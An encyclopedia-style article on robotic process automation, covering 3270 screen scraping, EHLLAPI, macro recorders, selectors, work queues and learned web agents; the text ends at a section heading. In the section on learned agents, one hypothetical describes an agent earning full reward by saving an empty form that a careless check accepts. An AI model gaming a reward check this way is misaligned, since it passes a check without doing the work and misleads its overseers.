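# Robotic process automation and early learned web-interaction agents

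## Software that operates other software through its screens

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a scripted business task by operating other programs through their user interfaces (the windows, forms and buttons that people use). A running instance of such a script is called a bot, which vendors also sell as a "software robot" or "digital worker". Companies use bots mainly for clerical work, such as moving records from a spreadsheet into a web form or entering bills into the accounts. From about 2017, researchers also trained programs to click and type on web pages, using rewards and human examples instead of a script. Since 2024, AI companies have offered computer-use agents, language models that operate ordinary software by reading the screen or page and issuing clicks and keystrokes.

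Definitions of RPA vary. In 2017, the IEEE Standards Association defined it as preconfigured software that follows business rules and a predefined order of activities across one or more unrelated systems, while people manage the exceptions (cases the script cannot finish). The literature review *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) notes that this definition omits imitation of a human user, a trait that several other publications name. The omission matters because RPA differs from older ways of connecting two programs by working through the screen as a person would.

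### Three ways to automate one invoice

Suppose a clerk receives an invoice as an email attachment. The clerk opens it and finds the supplier's name, invoice number, date and amount. The clerk then switches to the accounting system, opens a blank entry form, types the four values and presses Save. The accounting system has no API (application programming interface), which is a documented way for one program to call another without using the screen.

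Work of this kind is common. Renner's master's thesis describes a Finnish city that added bots to the accounts payable process at its shared services centre. *Robotic Process Mining* (2022) describes a task that closely resembles the invoice task. A worker downloads a spreadsheet of a student's credentials from an email and copies them into a web-based admission system. In *Process Mining and RPA*, van der Aalst calls people in such jobs the "glue" between programs.

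Programmers with access to the accounting software's source code could add a feature that takes invoices straight from the mailbox, or the company could replace both programs with a single product. In the mid-1990s many people expected a general tool, the workflow management system, to take over this kind of coordination. According to Van der Aalst, few organisations adopted it because the systems were expensive to apply, software from different vendors was hard to integrate, and real processes were more complicated than the people who drew diagrams of them wanted to believe.

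It could also call an API, if the vendor were willing to add one. A short program would then send the four values directly to the accounting system, which would check and store them without opening a form. This option often overlaps with changing the system, since somebody has to build the missing connection.

Software can also operate the screen as a clerk does. A bot opens the email, reads the values, opens the entry form in the accounting system, fills in each field and clicks Save. The accounting system receives the same input as before, so it doesn't need to be changed. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) describes such a bot as sitting on top of existing systems and interacting with them only through the presentation layer, the part of a program that people see and use.

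Organisations often automate a program through its screens because other methods are unavailable or too expensive. The program may be decades old, its vendor may have gone out of business, or somebody else may own the source code. *Understanding Enterprise RPA* (Chappell, 2016) describes a large class of processes that would be worth automating, but not at the cost of an API project, so they never reach the top of the IT department's list. Blue Prism, an RPA vendor, sponsored the paper, which is a reason to discount its general claim that RPA is simpler, faster and cheaper. But the paper also recommends APIs for complex and critical work, such as joining the main business systems of two merging companies.

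Van der Aalst draws a similar boundary based on how often cases occur. In a typical organisation, the most frequent 20% of process variants may account for 80% of the cases, and conventional automation pays for itself there. The rarest variants need human judgement. RPA makes it affordable to automate the routine work in between, which is too infrequent to justify a conventional project. Van der Aalst calls RPA "the poor man's workflow management solution".

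The drawback of automating software through its screens is that the screens may change. A vendor that publishes an API usually tries to keep it stable because other companies' programs depend on it, but vendors make no such commitment about the position of a button. In *How to Choose between Robotic Process Automation and Back-end System Automation*, Penttinen, Kasslin and Asatiani studied two automation projects at one telecommunications company and found that the choice of method was influenced by which parts of a system were stable. Automation through the screen requires stable interfaces, while the company preferred back-end automation where the underlying architecture was stable. Two projects are a small sample, but the finding is consistent with how the methods work.

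Errors also become harder for the company to notice. An API normally returns an explicit success or error code, whereas a bot has to infer from the next screen whether the invoice was entered. The bot also enters values without interpreting them. If a supplier redesigns its invoice and prints the due date where the invoice date used to be, a simple bot will enter the due date as the invoice date, and the form will accept it. Van der Aalst warns that recurring problems like this may be noticed late, and suggests that in some cases the software should only propose an entry for a person to confirm.

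### What a program can read from an interface

A bot can access the form a clerk sees on screen through several technical representations, and the one it uses largely determines what it can do reliably.

The oldest kind of screen that software has operated in this way is the terminal's character grid. Clerks used mainframe computers through text-only terminals, most importantly IBM's, which commonly displayed 24 rows of 80 characters. A program could connect to the mainframe in place of the terminal and read the same grid. Screen scraping means reading data from what a program displays instead of from its database or API. On a character grid it is exact, because the scraper receives the characters themselves and cannot mistake an 8 for a 3. But the grid has no labels that the scraper can rely on, so it has to find each value by its position. If it reads an amount from row 12, starting at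 column 40, and the mainframe's programmers insert a line above that row, it will read something else.

Desktop software offers more structure. Developers build forms from controls such as text boxes, buttons and drop-down lists, and the operating system can give other programs a description of these controls, called the accessibility tree. It exists mainly for assistive software such as screen readers, which read the screen aloud to blind users, but automation tools use it too. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview*, the root of the Windows version is the desktop, its children are the application windows, and menus, buttons and lists come below them. The tree can contain thousands of elements, so Windows builds parts of it only on request and offers filtered views, such as the "control view", which leaves out panels used only for layout.

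Browsers also build an accessibility tree. MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for each object in it: name, description, role and state. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a button with the role "button", the name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable", meaning that a user can reach it from the keyboard. The invoice form's Save button would have a similar entry wherever the designer had placed it. According to web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree*, assistive software also relays an intention such as "click" back to the application, which must interpret it. A bot can therefore press Save without moving a mouse pointer.

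How much the tree omits depends on the application's developers. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation*, programs can access "most" elements on the desktop. Developers who build their own controls can use a separate Microsoft programming interface to make them visible to other programs. If the accounting vendor drew its own table of invoice lines and skipped this step, the tree may contain one blank rectangle where the clerk sees twenty rows.

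For a web page, a program can also read the DOM (document object model), the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. The DOM holds every element, attribute and piece of text in the page's markup, so it is fuller than the accessibility tree, which the browser derives from it. It includes things the clerk never sees, such as hidden fields and the internal identifier of the amount box. An RPA developer can use that identifier in a selector, the stored description by which a script finds a field. However, the DOM does not contain the finished picture of the page. A cookie notice may cover the Save button while the button's entry in the tree stays the same, and a scanned invoice is a single image element with no text inside it.

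Software can also operate a program using the pixels of a screenshot. This is the only form of input that is always available, because every program with a screen produces it, even one on a distant server that sends only its picture to the user's machine. It is also the closest to what a human operator sees. Pixels carry no labels, however, so the software must recognise the letters, identify a grey rectangle as a button, guess from its shade whether it is active, and calculate where to click. Anything below the visible part of the page is missing from the screenshot until the software scrolls.

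Early screen tools often replayed recorded mouse positions, so they failed when a window moved. According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025), RPA addresses this by acting on logical interface elements instead of coordinates. Language models have since made raw pixels far more usable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating the right control in screenshots of professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still misses about one target in fourteen on that test. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which tracks the progress of computer-use agents through more than 2,800 intermediate goals, also lists mistaken clicks among the remaining failures.

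### Scripted bots and learned agents

Somebody writes every step of a scripted bot in advance. The simplest method is to press a record button, do the task once and let the tool generate a script that repeats it. Chappell describes a more careful method for bots that run unattended. The team first writes a design document covering the complete process, the possible exceptions and the response to each. For the invoice, one instruction might be to stop and put the email in a queue for the clerk if the message "duplicate invoice number" appears. The bot has no instructions for cases the team did not foresee.

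Some bots use machine learning but are still scripted, because people write the order of the steps. A trained component may read the handwriting on a scanned invoice or sort incoming emails by type. Van der Aalst observes that such components usually handle one well-defined task, and that vendors rarely use learning to decide what the bot does next.

With a learned agent, training produces that order. The field has its own vocabulary for this, and all of it applies to the invoice form:

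- An observation is what the agent receives at one moment, for example a screenshot or the DOM of the half-filled form, together with the instruction to enter this invoice.
- An action is one thing that the agent can do next, such as clicking a point, typing text or pressing a key.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training consists of adjusting them.
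- An episode is one complete attempt, from the blank form to a saved record or to a limit on the number of steps.
- The reward is a score that the training program gives the attempt, say 1 if the saved record matches the invoice and 0 if it does not.

In reinforcement learning, the agent runs through many episodes, and the training program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. Programmers don't have to specify where the amount goes, but they still write the check that awards a reward of 1. If a careless check tests only whether a record exists, an agent that saves an empty form earns the full reward.

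The invoice form also shows why such training can be slow. The reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only when the whole task has succeeded or failed. If the form takes eight steps and only one of ten possible actions is right at each step, an untrained agent choosing at random would complete it about once in a hundred million episodes. Until then, every attempt would score 0 and the training program would have nothing to reinforce.

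One remedy is to start with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task that pair each observation with the action the person took. Training a policy to predict that action is called behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. It gives the agent guidance at every step instead of only at the end. An RPA recorder also starts from a person doing the task, but it replays a single sequence. A cloned policy draws on many recordings and can respond to a form that appears in none of them, though it may respond badly. One wrong click can take the agent to a screen that no demonstrator reached, where the recordings offer little help.

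The choice between a script and a learned agent depends partly on who needs to be able to inspect it. An accountant can read a script and find the line that sends duplicates to the queue. A neural network has no such line, so its owners have to test it to find out how it treats duplicates. However, the agent may still find the Save button after a redesign that would stop a script.

### Timeline

- **1980s:** Programs on personal computers read the character grids of mainframe terminals and send keystrokes back.
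- **2001 to 2005:** Three companies that later lead the RPA market start up. Van der Aalst dates Blue Prism to 2001, Automation Anywhere to 2003 and UiPath to 2005.
- **2012:** Blue Prism coins the term "robotic process automation", according to Chappell's paper for the company. The products are older than the name.
- **2017 to 2022:** Researchers train agents by reinforcement learning and imitation on small web pages, many of them from a collection called MiniWoB. The ambition was already current at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, recalls in Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, that researchers in the company's earliest days discussed an agent that would work with pixels, a keyboard and a mouse.
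- **October 2024:** Anthropic's Computer Use is in beta testing. As Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls, it ran only inside a virtual computer, with a limited browser and a few applications. By the end of 2025 every major AI laboratory had shipped a prototype of its own, according to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026).
- **September 2026:** Dong reports a score of 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop software. OSWorld 2.0 is harder: Epoch AI describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. On the part of it that runs without internet access, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That figure gives credit for partly finished work. OpenAI advertises the model for filling in online forms and updating customer records, and Brockman's case for it is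 the one that RPA vendors had long made: people have spent years painstakingly writing connectors to tools that already have a usable screen.

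## Terminal emulators, screen scrapers and macro recorders

Programmers began to automate work through other programs' screens about forty years ago, on the text terminals of mainframe computers. They soon found that their programs had to detect when a screen had finished changing, and that the programs stopped working when somebody redesigned the screen. RPA later had the same problems.

### A screen made of fields

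The IBM 3270 was a family of terminals for mainframes, which IBM's manuals call hosts. IBM (1980) describes a memory buffer with one storage location for every character position on the display, or 1,920 locations for a screen of 24 rows and 80 columns. The host draws the screen by writing characters and control codes into the buffer.

Some of those codes divide the screen into fields. A field begins with an attribute byte, which occupies one screen position and looks like a blank. It sets the properties of every character up to the next attribute byte. The clerk cannot type in a protected field, so programmers use these for headings and labels. An unprotected field accepts typing, and a programmer can restrict it to numbers or hide its contents. The terminal also tracks which fields the clerk has changed, and normally sends only those to the host.

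In IBM's worked example, a sign-on screen, the label "NAME:" is one protected field and the blank space after it is a separate, unprotected one. The blank field extends to the next attribute byte, which leaves room for 17 characters. If a clerk types an eighteenth, the keyboard locks. Nothing in the data connects the label to the blank, so a program, like the clerk, has to rely on their being side by side to tell that they belong together.

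### Reading the screen from a PC

By the mid-1980s, many offices were replacing their terminals with PCs that ran a terminal emulator, a program that behaves like a 3270 terminal. IBM introduced HLLAPI (High Level Language Application Programming Interface) in 1984, according to *Terminal Termination Technologies* (Sipples, 2004), a paper by an IBM software architect. HLLAPI and its successor, EHLLAPI, let another program on the PC read the emulator's screen and send keystrokes to it, usually without displaying the screen.

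The name HLLAPI is slightly misleading, because it was an API for the emulator and gave no direct access to the mainframe application. The application still received keystrokes and sent back screens. IBM's EHLLAPI guide notes that the application cannot distinguish these keystrokes from ordinary typing.

A program uses the interface by calling a single routine with four values: a function number, a string of data, the length of the string and a position on the screen. Positions run from 1 in the top left corner to 1,920 in the bottom right, and row five starts at position 321. After most calls the routine returns a code, such as 0 for success, 4 if the host is busy or 24 if a search found nothing.

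Suppose that the accounting system from the invoice example runs on a mainframe, and a PC program has to look up the amount of invoice 20417. IBM (1987), in the programmer's guide for an entry-level emulator, documents all the functions that the program needs:

```
CONNECT to session "E"                         (function 1)
SEND KEYS "INV 20417", then Enter              (function 3)
repeat up to 20 times:
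    WAIT for the keyboard to unlock            (function 4)
    SEARCH the screen for "AMOUNT:"            (function 6)
    if found, leave the loop
    PAUSE for half a second                    (function 18)
if never found, report an error and stop
FIND the start of the next field               (function 31)
COPY that field into the variable "amount"     (function 34)
SEND KEY PF3 to go back to the menu            (function 3)
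DISCONNECT                                     (function 2)
```

The program searches for the label instead of reading a fixed position, so it finds the amount even if the label moves, as long as the amount is still in the next field.

A program that searches the screen for a prompt depends on the prompt's wording. IBM's EHLLAPI guide gives the example of a prompt that changes from "Enter Part Number:" to "Enter Component Number:". A clerk would probably respond correctly to the new prompt, but a program looking for the old text would not find it. Even a change from upper to lower case can send the program into its error routine.

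### Waiting for the screen to settle

The loop in the example both waits and searches because neither is enough alone. WAIT returns when the host unlocks the keyboard, or after a minute if the host is still busy. But some hosts unlock the keyboard almost immediately so that a fast typist can queue further requests. The 1987 guide therefore warns that an unlocked keyboard may not mean the transaction is complete, and advises programmers to search for an expected prompt as well.

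The search can also fail if the previous screen contained the label "AMOUNT:", because the program may find the old label before the new screen arrives. It will then copy the previous invoice's amount, and every function will return a success code.

A cruder solution is to pause for a fixed time after every screen. The pause has to be long enough for when the host is slow, so the program wastes time whenever the host is fast. If processing an invoice takes ten screens and the program waits one second at each, a thousand invoices involve nearly three hours of waiting.

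Part of the uncertainty came from the network. Many companies connected emulators to mainframes over internet protocols using TN3270E, a standard that Kelly (1998) set out for the Internet Engineering Task Force in *TN3270 Enhancements*. On IBM's own networks, the host and the terminal took turns sending, and each kept track of whose turn it was. TN3270E did not pass that information to the emulator. *TN3270E Functional Extensions* (Pullen and Williams, 1999) proposed an addition called contention resolution, and a revised draft (Pullen and Williams, 2002) explains the problem and how the addition fixes it.

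Under the original standard, the emulator received a marker at the end of each block of data. If the host had also unlocked the keyboard, the emulator had to treat the marker as permission to send. But hosts quite often finished a block without giving up their turn, so the emulator could send keystrokes while the host still had more to write. Some applications never unlocked the keyboard explicitly, because IBM's network rules implied the unlock at the end of an exchange. The emulator did not receive that implied signal, so it often hung.

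Contention resolution adds a few signals to the header of each message. The most important is a bit called the Send Data Indicator, which is 1 when the emulator has the turn to send and 0 when the host has it. A second bit indicates that the keyboard is unlocked in cases where the application left this implicit. The emulator may send only when the keyboard is unlocked and it has the turn. The host can now request the turn back from the emulator. Previously, the server between them had to reply in the emulator's place, which could lose data or hang the session.

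Sipples reports that IBM's software no longer had to wait a fixed period for each screen to settle, and that this had a "dramatic effect on throughput", though the paper gives no figures. The feature works only if both sides support it. According to HCL's *TN3270E Contention Resolution*, the company's Windows emulator requests it by default, but the server may refuse. Even where it works, the signal shows only whose turn it is. The host's turn can end with an error message instead of the invoice screen, so the program still has to check which screen it has received.

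### How screen scraping got its bad name

Better timing did not help when the screen itself changed. Sipples attributes the poor reputation of screen scraping to a sequence of four events:

1. Programmers wrote code to drive the mainframe screens into major parts of a new PC application and mixed it with new business logic.
2. Support staff installed the "finished" application on every PC.
3. Mainframe programmers changed a screen to meet a business need, perhaps by adding one input field to an order entry form.
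4. The PC application failed, and its programmers had to go back to the first step.

Suppose the PC application presses Tab three times to reach the quantity box. If the new field comes before that box, the third Tab stops one field short, and the application types the quantity in the wrong place. The mainframe programmers have made no mistake, because their clerks can see the new field and fill it in. The programmers may not even know that another department's software depends on the old layout.

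Some companies responded by rewriting their mainframe applications for new platforms, but Sipples notes that many of these projects failed. Others abandoned the PC applications and went back to terminal emulators, or kept the PC applications and put up with their failures. Still others looked for different ways to connect to the mainframe.

In Sipples's paper, IBM replied that the fault lay in how companies had built their applications. Mainframe screens had also become more stable by then, because companies were putting more of their new business logic on other platforms. A developer could now program each interaction once, on a server, and offer it to other applications as a web service. For example, an application could get an order's status by sending the server a shipment number, without containing any code for the screen. When the screen changed, the developer would repair one service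 instead of an application on every PC.

Sipples also recommends running this software on the mainframe itself, partly so that the mainframe staff, who change the screens, will take responsibility for it. This is good advice for any kind of interface automation, but an organisation can follow it only if it controls both the software and the interface, which is not the case when a company's bot fills in a supplier's web form.

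The paper promotes IBM's own product for wrapping screens and gives no data on how often screens changed. Its argument about containing the damage is still sound, because it follows from the number of copies that somebody has to repair. Its argument about stability is weaker outside the setting of old mainframe applications, which companies had largely stopped developing. Website owners redesign their sites as they please.

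### Recording keystrokes and clicks

A macro recorder avoids most of the programming by replaying what a person did. It may store each step as a keystroke, a point on the screen, a name in the page's code, a visible label or a small picture, and this choice largely determines which changes will make the replay fail.

The simplest recorders store keystrokes. EHLLAPI supported such macros. IBM's guide describes a program that intercepts Alt+Y, moves the cursor to column 35 of the second line and types a company's name and address. A keystroke macro depends on where the cursor is, and it can fail because of the length of the data it types. On some 3270 screens, the cursor jumps to the next field as soon as the current one is full. A macro that types a name and then presses Tab therefore reaches the next field if the name is short, but skips past it if the name exactly fills the current field.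 If a name is shorter than the previous entry, the end of that entry may remain in the field unless the macro erases it first.

Graphical interfaces added the mouse, and early recorders stored the coordinates of each click. Replay failed when a window moved, and clicks could also miss their targets after a change of screen resolution or font size, even in an unchanged application.

Web pages let macro recorders identify controls by their attributes instead of their screen positions. iMacros, which Mathias Roth created in 2001, recorded browser actions as short text commands. One of its sample macros, which runs a Google search, identifies the search box as the first text input named "q" in the form named "f", and the button by its internal name and the words "Google Search". The macro therefore still works if the box moves elsewhere on the page. But it will fail if Google's developers rename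 the field, and if they add another matching field earlier in the form, it will select the wrong one.

The commercial editions of iMacros could use image recognition for content that had no such names, including Flash animations and Java applets. This kind of recorder stores a small picture of the button and searches the screen for it. It can still find a button that has moved, but a new colour scheme or a different zoom level can alter the button's appearance enough to prevent a match. Progress, the last owner of iMacros, discontinued it in November 2022, and because browsers have changed, it no longer works properly in their current versions.

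*End-User Programming for the Web* (Bolin, 2005) compares iMacros's contemporaries, including LiveAgent and WebVCR, two recorders that stored a user's form entries and clicks on links. LiveAgent was a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet. It added code to each page to record the user's actions, but could not handle pages sent over an encrypted connection. WebVCR avoided this limitation by running inside the browser.

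### Scripts written in the words on the page

Researchers also tried to let people without programming training automate websites. One approach is programming by demonstration, in which a person gives an example and the software works out a general instruction from it. In LAPIS, an experimental browser, a user could highlight part of a page and receive suggested descriptions that matched it, such as "image in first row in second table".

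Bolin's own system, Chickenfoot, was an extension for the Firefox browser. The user still wrote a script, but identified each item by the words visible near it. The command `click("Google Search")` clicked the button with that label, and `enter("username", "Michael")` typed "Michael" into the username field. Most other tools required the user to study the page's code, either to match patterns in its text or to give a path through the DOM, such as one to the second section of the fifth chapter. That path selects the wrong section if someone inserts an earlier chapter.

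Chickenfoot found the box for a label by comparing the positions of the text and the boxes on the displayed page. Bolin ran a web survey to learn what people would call various boxes, and the answers varied widely. Answers for one box on an MIT emergency contact form, apparently for the middle initial of the second contact, included "MI2", "Notify Mi Two" and "backup contact mi". On Yahoo's home page, "Search" was ambiguous because it matched more than one box.

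These results show why a recorder that stored labels was hard to build. Chickenfoot logged only the user's page visits. To record typing, it would have had to choose a good label for each text box, and Yahoo's main search box matched both "Search the Web" and "Images". Bolin left this as an open problem. A later prototype accepted less formal scripts, translating phrases such as "click search button" into Chickenfoot code.

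Chickenfoot also had to wait for pages to load. When a script tried to read a page that was still loading, Chickenfoot suspended the script and checked every tenth of a second until the browser reported that the page was complete. Users therefore did not have to write a loop like the one in the EHLLAPI example. But as Bolin observes, more and more sites were running code in the browser that changed the page after it had loaded, and a "load complete" signal does not cover those changes.

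Scripts that find items by their visible labels should keep working after many changes to a page's hidden code, but not after the labels are reworded. Bolin acknowledges that a Chickenfoot script could then fail silently, or carry on and return a wrong result. He proposes that scripts store the DOM path of each item they use, compare it with the path on the next run, and stop with a warning if the two differ too much. He also proposes testing scripts on archived versions of websites to see how long they kept working. Bolin had done neither, so his thesis provides no evidence on whether labels lasted longer than paths. Other researchers later measured how often both kinds of reference break.

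### What RPA inherited and what it added

Much of RPA was already present in these tools. The recorder and the stored description of a screen element came from macro software. IBM's 1987 guide describes a "programmed operator" that works without human intervention, although its examples come from running a data centre: monitoring response times, operating the system console and stress testing. One function of the interface locked the keyboard so that a user could not interfere halfway through a series of transactions. Another, Trace, reported each call and its return code for debugging. It was no substitute for a permanent record, because its messages went to the PC's screen and could overlap with those of the application.

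RPA vendors combined methods that had been separate, so that one script could use several kinds of interface. EHLLAPI worked only with terminals and Chickenfoot only with web pages, but the invoice task starts in an email program and ends in an accounting system. Blue Prism objected to the label "screen scraper" for its product, but reading and operating other programs' screens remained central to RPA tools.

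The larger addition was central management through an orchestrator, a server that schedules bots, gives them work and passwords, and keeps their logs. It deals with the second of Sipples's four steps, because a developer can correct a script once and distribute it to every bot, but it does not prevent the third, in which the application's owner changes the screen.

RPA also changed exception handling. IBM's EHLLAPI guide suggests displaying "No Response From Host. Retry?" when a host does not answer, but this is useful only if somebody is sitting at the PC. An unattended bot can leave an invoice it cannot process for a clerk and start on the next one.

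## How a robotic process automation bot is built and run

### Choosing the process

Before building a bot for the invoice task, the company has to decide whether the work suits one. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, recommend processes that are high-volume, standardized, governed by explicit rules, and mature, meaning well documented and stable. These criteria were first used to choose work to outsource, and RPA experts and early customers reported that they suited bots as well. The evidence is practitioners' opinion rather than a comparison of successful and failed projects, and Blue Prism sponsored the research. But the way bots work gives a reason for each criterion.

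Volume matters because most of the work comes before the bot enters its first invoice. Someone has to document the task, identify the fields on the screen and test the script, however many invoices the bot will enter. O2, a British mobile phone company, automated a process only if doing so would save the work of at least three full-time employees. Three clerks who each worked seven and a half hours a day and took four minutes per invoice would enter about 340 invoices a day. A task that takes 45 minutes would meet O2's threshold at 30 a day.

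A bot applies only the rules that somebody has written down, so it will treat "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" as different places unless a rule equates them. O2 found that it had left some rules unwritten when it let customers order the iPhone in advance. Some customers placed the same order several times, and the bot shipped them several phones, although a clerk would probably have realised that they wanted only one.

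A standard procedure keeps the script small. If three offices enter invoices through three different forms, the developer has to build and test three sets of steps. In a mature process, the rules have mostly stopped changing and staff have already seen most of the exceptions, so the developer can ask them how to handle each one.

Lacity and colleagues do not consider a process less suitable for automation just because it has many steps and variables. This holds for the logic of the process, but each extra step is another chance for something on the screen to go wrong. If each step works 99.9% of the time, a bot will finish a 100-step task only about 90% of the time.

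Some tasks are not worth doing and can be dropped instead of automated. O2's staff used to check hundreds of thousands of orders to find the occasional one that had not gone out, although the ordering process was 99.99% accurate. A bot could have done the checking, but O2 stopped the checks altogether.

Process mining can help with the choice. Many business systems log each step in a case and when it happened, and process mining software uses these logs to reconstruct the paths that cases took. It might show, for example, that one in six invoices goes back to the purchasing department before entry, which nobody mentioned in interviews. But an accounting system's log shows only that a clerk saved a record, not how the clerk copied the values from the email. To find that out, a company has to record the clerks' clicks and keystrokes, as *Robotic Process Mining* describes. Both methods describe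 only past work, so a developer still has to decide which paths the bot should follow.

### Recording or drawing the steps

The quickest way to produce a script is to record it. In *Record Power Automate for desktop actions*, a training exercise for Microsoft's RPA product, the learner starts the recorder, opens a new invoice in an invoicing program, fills in the date, account, contact, amount and status, and saves it. The learner has to wait several seconds between actions and move between fields with the mouse instead of the keyboard. The learner must also edit the date even if it is already correct, because otherwise the recording would contain no step for the date and the bot would always accept the default.

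Running the recording enters the same invoice again. To make it work for other invoices, the developer replaces each recorded value with a variable, so that the step "type 250.00 in the amount box" becomes "type the amount of the current invoice". The developer must also add steps for situations that did not occur during the recording, such as responding to an error message.

Blue Prism has no record button. *Introducing Blue Prism* (Chappell, 2017), another paper that the company sponsored, describes how the developer first builds a "business object" for the accounting system. This object contains a list of the elements on each screen and a set of actions that use them, such as "log in", "find invoice" and "enter invoice". The developer draws each action as a flowchart. The login action starts the program, waits for the login screen, enters the user name and password, clicks the Login button,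 and waits for a screen that shows whether the login worked. If either wait exceeds its time limit, the action goes to an error handler.

A second flowchart, called the process, puts the actions in order: take an invoice, check whether it is already in the accounts, and enter it if it isn't. In Blue Prism, a process can't read, write or click anything on the screen directly, so if the entry form changes, the developer normally has to correct only the business object.

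The team then has to test the bot, often without a test version of the accounting system. In that case, Chappell recommends running it on the live system while an expert watches every step, and considers this no riskier than training a new employee. The comparison holds only while the expert is watching, because an unsupervised bot can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of records before anybody notices.

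### A selector in full

Both methods produce steps such as "type the amount in this box", and the tool needs a selector to find the box. Suppose that the accounting system runs in a browser. In UiPath's format, the selector for the amount box might be:

```
<html app='chrome.exe' title='New invoice - Accounts' />
<webctrl tag='INPUT' parentid='invoiceForm' id='amount' aaname='Amount' />
```

Each line is a node. As UiPath's *About Selectors* explains, the last node describes the target, and the ones before it describe the elements that contain it, starting with the application's top window. The attributes have the following meanings:

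- `app` is the program that owns the window, here the Chrome browser.
- `title` is the title of the page.
- `tag` is the type of element in the page's code. An `INPUT` is a box or button that takes input from the user.
- `parentid` is the identifier of an element that encloses the box, here the form.
- `id` is the identifier that the website's programmers gave the box itself.
- `aaname` is the box's accessibility name, which often matches the visible label.

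When the bot reaches this step, the tool looks through the open browser pages for one whose program and title match the first node. It then searches that page for an element that matches every attribute in the second. If it finds one, it types the amount; otherwise, it keeps searching until a time limit runs out and then reports an error.

All the fields on the form are in the same window, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the selector's first line, which identifies the window, for each field. UiPath stores that line once, in a container around the steps, and combines it with each field's shorter selector when the bot runs.

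An exact match fails if a value changes between runs. After the bot saves an invoice, for example, the page title might change to "Invoice 20417 - Accounts". The developer can replace the varying part with a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any number of characters, so that `title='* - Accounts'` matches the page before and after the save. UiPath can also add the wildcard automatically if the developer points to the same element in two differently named windows.

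A looser option is fuzzy matching, which accepts similar values. The developer sets a level between 0 and 1, and higher levels require greater similarity. In UiPath's *Fuzzy Search*, a selector with the misspelt name "Colorker" finds an image named "Colorpicker" at a level of 0.4. If several elements match, the tool acts on the first. On an invoice form, a level that low might let "Net amount" match "Amount", and the bot would type the total in the wrong box without reporting an error.

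The developer can reduce this risk with an anchor, a nearby element that identifies the target by its position. UiPath allows up to three anchors. The developer can then write a selector that matches every text box on the form, and the tool picks the one beside the label "Amount". Bolin's Chickenfoot found text boxes in a similar way.

Other vendors use different notation for much the same structure. Microsoft's *Build a custom selector* gives this one for a window of the Notepad text editor:

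```
:desktop > window[Name="Notes.txt - Notepad"][Process="Notepad"]
```

The developer can change "equal to" to a condition such as "contains" or "starts with", or put a variable in place of the file name. A variable would let the invoice bot click the row of whichever supplier it is handling. The developer can also store several selectors for one element, and the tool tries them in order until one works.

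The attributes come from the interface representations described in the first section. Microsoft's tool reads a web page's HTML attributes through a browser extension. For desktop programs, it normally reads the filtered accessibility tree, according to Microsoft's *Automate using UI elements*. The developer can switch to the unfiltered tree for programs with unusual controls, or to an older accessibility system for programs that predate the current one.

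### Images and recognised text

Sometimes the bot has no attributes to read, for example because the supplier runs the accounting system on a remote desktop. Microsoft's *Inspect UI elements* notes that Power Automate can detect the elements there only if an additional program is running on the remote machine. If the supplier refuses to install that program, the bot has to work from an image of the screen.

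It can search the picture for a stored image, or it can use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters. The three methods compare as follows for the invoice form:

| | Selector | Image | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the script stores | Attributes of the element | A small picture of it | The words on or near it |
| How the bot finds Save | Finds the element named "Save" | Finds the part of the screen that looks like the stored picture | Finds the word "Save" and clicks there |
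| How the bot reads an amount | Copies the characters from the element | Cannot read text it has no picture of | Recognises the digits, sometimes wrongly |
| What it needs | Access to the page or accessibility tree | A visible element that looks the same as before | Visible and legible text |

Selectors are usually the first choice because they return exact text, and with some programs they work even when another window covers the form. OCR can misread an amount without any sign of the error in the result. An image search cannot choose between two identical Save buttons without another clue, such as a nearby label.

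Developers often combine the methods. UiPath lets them attach several to the same element, including image matching and "Computer Vision", which uses a trained model to recognise controls in an image of the screen. The newer "semantic selector" uses AI to match an element by its role and purpose. UiPath offers it mainly as a fallback when an ordinary selector fails. It uses the DOM, not images, so it does not solve the remote desktop problem.

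### From the mailbox to the work queue

Developers usually divide the invoice task between two scripts. The first opens the mailbox, reads each invoice and puts its values in a work queue, a list of cases waiting for a bot. The second takes cases from the queue and types their values into the accounting system. UiPath's *About Queues and Transactions* describes the same division for invoices. Each case in the queue is a queue item, and handling one item, here entering one invoice, is a transaction.

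The first script has to extract the supplier, invoice number, date and amount from documents that every supplier lays out differently. Early bots used a template for each supplier that recorded the position of each value. Document-extraction models replace most of these templates. Engineers train such a model on many invoices in which people have marked the values, and it learns to find them in layouts that were not in the training data. It typically returns each value with a confidence score, for example "amount: 250.00, 0.97". If the score is above a threshold the company sets, the script puts the invoice in the queue. Otherwise, it sends the invoice to a clerk.

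The model supplies the values, but the script still determines what happens to them, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the model misreads an amount, the script can catch the error by checking that the net amount and the tax add up to the total. A model that chose the steps could skip that check or pay an invoice that nobody had approved.

A queue item needs a reference so that people and programs can find it. The supplier's number followed by the invoice number is a good choice, because it stays the same if the supplier sends the invoice twice. If UiPath is set to require unique references within a queue, it rejects the second copy with a "Duplicate Reference" error. The first script must catch this error and continue. Otherwise the whole job fails, and one repeated invoice delays the rest of the mailbox.

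The developer can also specify the format of an item, for example requiring the amount to be a number and the invoice number not to be blank. UiPath limits an item's data to 256,000 characters, so the script stores a large scan elsewhere and puts a link to it in the item. The queue releases items with a deadline before those without one and otherwise orders them by priority, so the company can enter urgent invoices first.

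### The orchestrator and the virtual desktops

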